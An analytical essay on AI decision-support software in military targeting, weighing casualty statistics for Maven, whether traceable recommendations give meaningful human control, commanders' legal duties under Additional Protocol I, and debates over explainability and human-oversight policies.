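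The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, although the warning concerns 2023 data. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* states that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the counting method may have changed partway through the later period.

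Shabibi does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths. The title of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a sequence of events, and the article acknowledges that other factors contributed. It mainly concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right, but the numbers don't show that AI made targeting less accurate either.

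Deaths per strike may also be the wrong measure for judging Maven, because it is partly meant to find more targets. Software that makes each strike safer can still lead to more deaths if it increases the number of strikes. With 153 strikes, deaths per strike would have had to fall from 0.39 to 0.16 to keep the total at 25.

With internal records, investigators could compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not, within the same months and under the same rules. But which strikes used it remains classified, and even full records would cover too few strikes to settle whether the two groups differed. Investigators would need roughly 600 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 9 in 64 and 31 in 153, and there were only 217 strikes in total over the four years.

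Records would be more useful for examining individual cases. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

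The public learned of Maven's part in that attack only in 2026, from Manson's book. The software apparently detected the vehicle correctly. An investigator would need to know why somebody concluded that the people in it were a threat, and whether the software contributed to that conclusion.

### From a traceable recommendation to human control

The claim that traceability keeps people in control depends on an argument that its defenders seldom write out in full. It goes roughly like this:

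1. Every recommendation comes with a trace.
2. If a recommendation comes with a trace, the reviewer can challenge it.
3. If the reviewer can challenge every recommendation, the use of force is under meaningful human control.
4. Therefore, the use of force is under meaningful human control.

The argument works only if the word "can" changes its meaning halfway through. It may mean that the reviewer is allowed to object, or that she has a realistic chance of noticing a mistake and stopping the strike. If being allowed to object is enough, meaningful control is so easy to achieve that an officer with 20 seconds per target would have it. If she needs a realistic chance, a trace is not enough, because she also needs time, knowledge and a commander who will listen.

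A defender could reply that a trace is only one of several requirements for control. That position is much better, and it is compatible with the official principles on traceability. But it means that a trace alone does not establish control, so an army would have to show separately that it meets the other requirements.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that the demand for control, developed for autonomous weapons, should extend to decision support. They distinguish situations where time is inherently short from those where commanders make it short.

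Their example of an inherent shortage of time is nuclear early warning, since a missile typically arrives within 30 minutes of launch. AI might detect a launch sooner, but officials would then have to check whether the AI was right. If it saves three minutes and the check takes five, they have two minutes less to decide than they would without it.

In Gaza, by contrast, the pressure reportedly came from superiors. One intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the army judged its targeting staff by how many targets they produced. A commander can end that kind of pressure with an order, unlike the time pressure created by a missile's speed.

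### The responsible person in the theory of control

The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), also uses the word "tracing", but in a quite different sense. It sets two conditions for such control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The headquarters software fails this condition in the clinic case. Its users have every reason not to bomb patients, but the software responded to an old label instead of what was in the building.

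The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that other people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

The idea comes from philosophical work on moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits somebody, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink and drive. In the same way, the person responsible for what happened to the clinic could be the official who approved the software for use with an outdated database, rather than the analyst. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) takes a similarly broad view and calls for human judgment to be built into every stage of a system's life, from before development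 to review after use.

A complete data record doesn't satisfy the tracing condition. Suppose the log lists the analyst, the lawyer and the commander. Nobody had told the analyst that the software ignores the age of entries, the lawyer assumed the analyst had checked the building, and the commander assumed both had. If the official who bought the software didn't understand it either, the log lists everybody who approved the strike, but none of them meets the condition.

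Conversely, a commander might have trained with the software for a year, know that it ignores dates, and accept that she will have to answer for its mistakes. She would meet the condition even if a power cut destroyed the log, although an investigator would find that much harder to prove.

Confusing the two kinds of tracing can lead an army to believe that good records give it control. It can also lead investigators to blame whoever approved the recommendation last. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A record showing that the analyst spent forty seconds on a recommendation can make her look negligent if it leaves out how many targets she had to review that morning.

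### What the law asks of a commander

No treaty on the conduct of war requires an explanation for each AI recommendation. The relevant duties are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

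"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Getting a new photograph of a fixed building with a six-year-old database entry is probably feasible, but it may not be if a missile is about to leave the building. If the trace shows the date of the entry, the commander can see which building needs a new photograph.

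The protocol also says that, in cases of doubt, attackers must presume that a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school or a house, is not helping the enemy's military effort. This would protect the clinic only if somebody recognised it as a civilian building. Reviewers who see the label "probable command post" may never have the doubt that the rule requires.

Courts judge commanders by what they could have known at the time. In the Galić case, over the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". The case concerned excessive harm to civilians, but lawyers speak more generally of a "reasonable commander".

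A trace can therefore count against a commander as well as for him. If he could have seen the date of the clinic's entry with one click, a court could well decide that the date was available and that he should have looked. Without a trace, he could more plausibly say that he had no reason to doubt the label. An army worried about liability might prefer less traceable software, unless the law treats choosing such software as a failure to take precautions.

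*Through a Glass, Darkly* notes that there are no clear guidelines on how much a commander has to understand. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for the Danish defence ministry, recommends giving commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard.

That information describes the system as a whole. For the clinic, the commander would also need to know what "87 percent" refers to, how old the evidence is, and whether anyone has looked for signs of civilian use. He wouldn't need to know how the model combined its inputs.

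Assaad and Dorsey (2025) stress in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use. They want developers to plan for explanations and audits from the start, and armies to keep decisions auditable up to the assessment after a strike. They point out that the legal review of a new weapon required by Article 36 of the protocol may not reveal how an army will use it. In their view, even Lavender could have passed such a review. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its users later adapted it for targeting, a change that arguably calls for a new review.

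Even good records may not show that anyone committed a crime. Attackers who honestly mistake what a building is usually lack the intent that a war crime requires, though the state may still be responsible for the attack. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) lists strikes that American officials described as mistakes or accidents, including the one on the hospital in Kunduz. A log can help to test such a description, for example by showing whether a warning reached the people who approved the strike.

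Amoroso and colleagues go further in the case of Gaza, arguing that an army which knows its system is wrong about 10 percent of the time accepts that it is virtually certain to attack people it is not allowed to attack, and so breaks the law. The error rate alone doesn't establish this, because every long target list contains mistakes, including lists that people draw up by hand, and the law requires armies to take feasible steps to find them. Their argument is much stronger when they combine the error rate with the reported 20-second reviews, though the Israeli army disputes that account.

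### Does a commander need an explanation?

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks commanders do need an explanation of a system's recommendations. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), he argues from their main duties. To distinguish fighters from civilians, commanders have to make an honest and reasonable judgment about the facts, which is difficult if they don't know what a recommendation is based on. To verify a target, they have to know what information made it a target and how the system weighed that information.

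Sullivan's argument seems weakest on how the system weighed the information. A new photograph of patients outside the clinic would verify what the building is, even if nobody could explain the model. The commander needs evidence about the building, and an explanation of the software is only one way to get it.

The argument is stronger for proportionality, where a commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, because a photograph can't verify that judgment. If the software rates a strike as acceptable, the commander has to know what it counted as harm and what it assumed about the value of the target. Otherwise he has accepted a moral judgment without knowing what it was. This would happen, for example, if the estimate left out the block of flats next to the clinic and he wasn't told.

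Sullivan acknowledges a common belief that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain. Suppose an opaque model makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch 30 percent of them, so 70 get through. An explainable model makes 120 errors, also in 1,000 recommendations, but its explanations raise the catch rate to 45 percent, so 66 get through. At a catch rate of 40 percent, 72 would get through and the opaque model would be safer. In the drone experiments, detailed displays did not raise the catch rate, which is a reason to doubt that explanations would offset the extra errors.

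Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that explanations are valuable but thinks they mostly help the wrong people for Sullivan's purposes. Engineers can use them to train a system and find out why it failed, but Wood argues that they are far less useful to the people who use the system in combat.

He begins with autonomous weapons, many of which contain no AI or only programs simple enough to explain. If a weapon with opaque AI acts without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. Reading explanations in advance wouldn't help much either, because nobody can list every situation the weapon might meet.

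When a person does supervise the system, according to Wood, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the mistake, but a full one may take too long to read or require an engineer's training. He cites an image classifier that produced nearly identical heatmaps of the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky and the evidence that the same picture showed a flute.

Wood would rather have people get to know a particular system well, as a handler knows a dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and knows which of them mean that Buddy has found food. An animal psychologist might be better than Wood at explaining how dogs behave but worse at predicting what Buddy will do. Wood argues that soldiers can likewise learn when an opaque system is likely to misbehave without knowing why.

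Wood also fears that explainability will become a "check box" that armies tick before giving a system to people who barely know it. He gives the example of the Vincennes, whose crew's mistake didn't come from opaque software. An explanation of how Aegis worked would not have corrected what the operators were telling each other.

The comparison with a dog works less well for target lists. Wood finds out within seconds whether Buddy has found food, so he can learn what each sniff means. A headquarters may never find out what a building was, and an analyst who uses the software for years without that feedback may gain confidence instead of skill. The software also changes with every update, and half of Maven's 100,000 users are new to it. These are problems for Wood's remedy, but they also suggest that the danger he describes is real.

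His argument is also limited to explanations of how a system reached its output, and mainly concerns weapons. It doesn't count against simpler traces such as the date of a database entry, which is short, concerns the evidence rather than the model, and can be understood without an engineering degree. If he is right that explanations help most with design and repair, that supports keeping detailed records for investigators, even if reviewers see only a few lines of them.

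Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, develop the idea that good judgment can make up for opacity. In their example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewer sees from the footage that he has no weapon. The reviewer doesn't need to know why the system was wrong, but she does need the footage. The analyst has no equivalent view of the inside of the clinic. Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a finite resource, which is an argument against asking one person to review sixty targets in a short time.

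### When oversight rules protect the software

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Ben Green argues against relying on human reviewers as the main safeguard, because the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software or deciding not to use it. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

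This could happen at the headquarters. An official who would refuse to buy software that bombs the wrong building one time in ten might accept the same error rate in software that only recommends targets, reasoning that three people have to approve each strike. Those three people could still miss most of the errors. After the strike on the clinic, the vendor can say that the software only made a suggestion, and the official can say that the analyst should have checked.

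One objection is that catching 30 percent of errors is much better than catching none, so removing the reviewers would lead to more deaths. Green can accept this, because he objects to using the reviewers' presence to justify the software. An army could keep its reviewers but not count them as a safeguard until it has measured what they catch.

He proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. The headquarters could gather this evidence by planting errors and measuring how many its own staff catch at their normal workload.

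Public approval is harder to apply to armed forces, because an enemy who learned which errors reviewers miss could exploit them. A parliamentary committee could examine the detailed results in secret, and the army could publish an overall catch rate without saying which kinds of building its analysts get wrong.

In November 2026, states at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to start treaty talks on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, a treaty would not cover Maven, because the UN definition of such weapons applies only to a system that both selects and strikes a target.
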